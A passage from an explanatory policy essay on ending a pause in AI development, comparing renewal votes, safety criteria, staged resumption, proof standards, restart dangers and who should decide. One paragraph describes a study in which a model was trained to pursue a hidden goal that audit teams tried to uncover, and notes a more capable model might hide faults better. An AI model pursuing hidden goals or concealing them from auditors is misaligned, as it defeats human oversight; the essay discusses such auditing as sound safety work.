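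Under renewal by vote, a named body, such as a commission, decides at short intervals whether to continue the pause. That body can respond to new evidence sooner than a legislature with one distant deadline. The main danger is that renewal becomes a habit. Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys human embryos in a yearly spending law in 1996, and has renewed the ban every year since. A voting body can also deadlock, as EU governments did over the sweetcorn, so the law should specify what happens if neither side wins.

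Lifting a ban once safety criteria are met worked for the grounded airliners because engineers knew which part had failed and could test the repair. This approach fails if nobody can devise a suitable test, if companies learn to pass the test without becoming safer, or if officials can ignore the result, as they could in Germany. Some proposals would instead lift the ban once rules are passed. Sanders's moratorium on data centres would end when Congress passed AI safety legislation, much as the EU's halt on modified crops ended after it adopted labelling rules. This condition is easy to check, but weak legislation would satisfy it.

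Staged resumption allows a little more at each step, with time to look for problems in between. Japan has restarted its reactors this way. A new regulator checked each plant against stricter standards. The first reactor restarted under those standards in August 2015, and 14 had restarted by the end of 2025. The recombinant DNA guidelines also loosened in steps. For AI, a government could raise a limit on training gradually and stop if tests found something alarming. The weakness is that a model at one step may behave well because it is not yet capable enough to do serious harm, and a series of uneventful steps would then create confidence in a next step that was much more dangerous.

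A staged resumption with fixed review dates seems the most workable of these options for a pause of a year or two. Reviewers would have new evidence at each step, and a mistake at one step need not commit anyone to the next. This approach is much less suitable for people who expect the next few model generations to cause extinction, since they believe some steps would be irreversible.

### What halt advocates would accept as proof

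People who want a complete halt mostly reject a fixed end date. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place until developers could build superintelligence safely, which they think may take decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) would require "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 saying that a prohibition should be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

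These conditions specify how confident people should be, but not which measurements would justify that confidence. Scher and colleagues themselves write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". No company could meet the conditions today, so critics can reasonably call the halt an indefinite ban. Its supporters can answer that the lack of a test is a reason not to build the system. This answer applies the strong precautionary principle. It is easier to defend for a risk of extinction than it was for Golden Rice, but it still gives researchers no target to work towards.

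A record of safe releases could not provide the proof either. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one model in 100 would cause a catastrophe, an assessor would need to see about 300 comparable models released without a catastrophe, and the world would have taken the risk each time. The confidence would have to come mainly from understanding how the models work.

The two conditions in the 2025 statement may also conflict. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2015, 88 percent of the members of a large American scientific society thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, but only 37 percent of the public agreed. Such food would have met the condition of scientific consensus but failed the condition of public support. Negotiators of an AI treaty should decide beforehand whether public opposition alone could keep a halt in force.

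A government could make part of the safety condition measurable. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three of them discovered the goal. A government could require auditors to find, for example, 95 out of 100 such planted faults before it raises a limit on training. Success would be encouraging evidence that auditors can find the kinds of faults people know how to plant. It would be weaker evidence about a more capable model, which might have unforeseen kinds of faults and be better at hiding them.

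Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt is "not a complete strategy". In their judgement, the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war are low under a halt, but the risk that the world becomes stuck with harmful values or institutions is medium. That risk gives even supporters of a long halt a reason to want regular reviews.

### The danger of restarting

AI development may be more dangerous just after a pause ends than just before it began, because companies could use the whole overhang at once, all starting their largest training runs together and competing to finish first. A gradually rising cap on the size of training runs would prevent this. If the overhang after three years were 62-fold, a cap that doubled every three months would spread the increase over about a year and a half.

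After a pause, people would also be out of practice. When the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again, it required software changes, checks on each aircraft and new pilot training. AI companies could likewise rehearse their safety procedures on smaller models before training larger ones. Evaluators would need to prepare too, because tests written before the pause might not suit methods invented during it.

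An unplanned restart would be the most dangerous kind. If a country suddenly left an international agreement, the others might resume at full speed. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea used this provision in 2003. An AI agreement could require a longer notice period, keep inspectors in the data centres until that period ended, and specify in advance the limits that the remaining members would follow. A country determined to race might ignore these rules, but the others would still have a plan other than racing immediately.

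### Who should decide

AI companies know the most about their models but also have the most to gain from an early restart. An independent agency would have less to gain, although the incentives that Schmidt described at the FDA might lead its officials to prolong the pause. One remedy is to require officials to publish estimates of the risk from restarting and the deaths from delay. By the break-even rule, three more months of pause would be justified only if they cut the chance of extinction by at least about 0.02 percentage points, assuming AI would avert a tenth of all deaths. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, but officials who published an estimate would have to explain why they thought another three months was worthwhile.

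A legislature or a referendum gives the decision more legitimacy. Swiss voters decided to impose the country's reactor ban and will decide whether to lift it, but the two votes are almost ten years apart, and AI models improve within months. Elected politicians could reasonably set the acceptable risk and the final deadline, while an agency decides whether each stage meets the standard. The disputes over Biblis and over Anderson's review suggest that the law should also require independent technical advice before the government acts, and that supporters and opponents of the pause should agree on the reviewers before anyone knows their findings.

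For an international halt, Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that would begin with only the United States and China. They argue that a small council could change the rules more easily. But it would also let two governments decide on a risk that everyone else would share, which is hard to reconcile with Häggström's demand for consent from most of the world's population. Other countries could vote on lifting the halt but not on every technical adjustment. That would make a reckless restart less likely, but it would also give more governments the power to prolong the halt.
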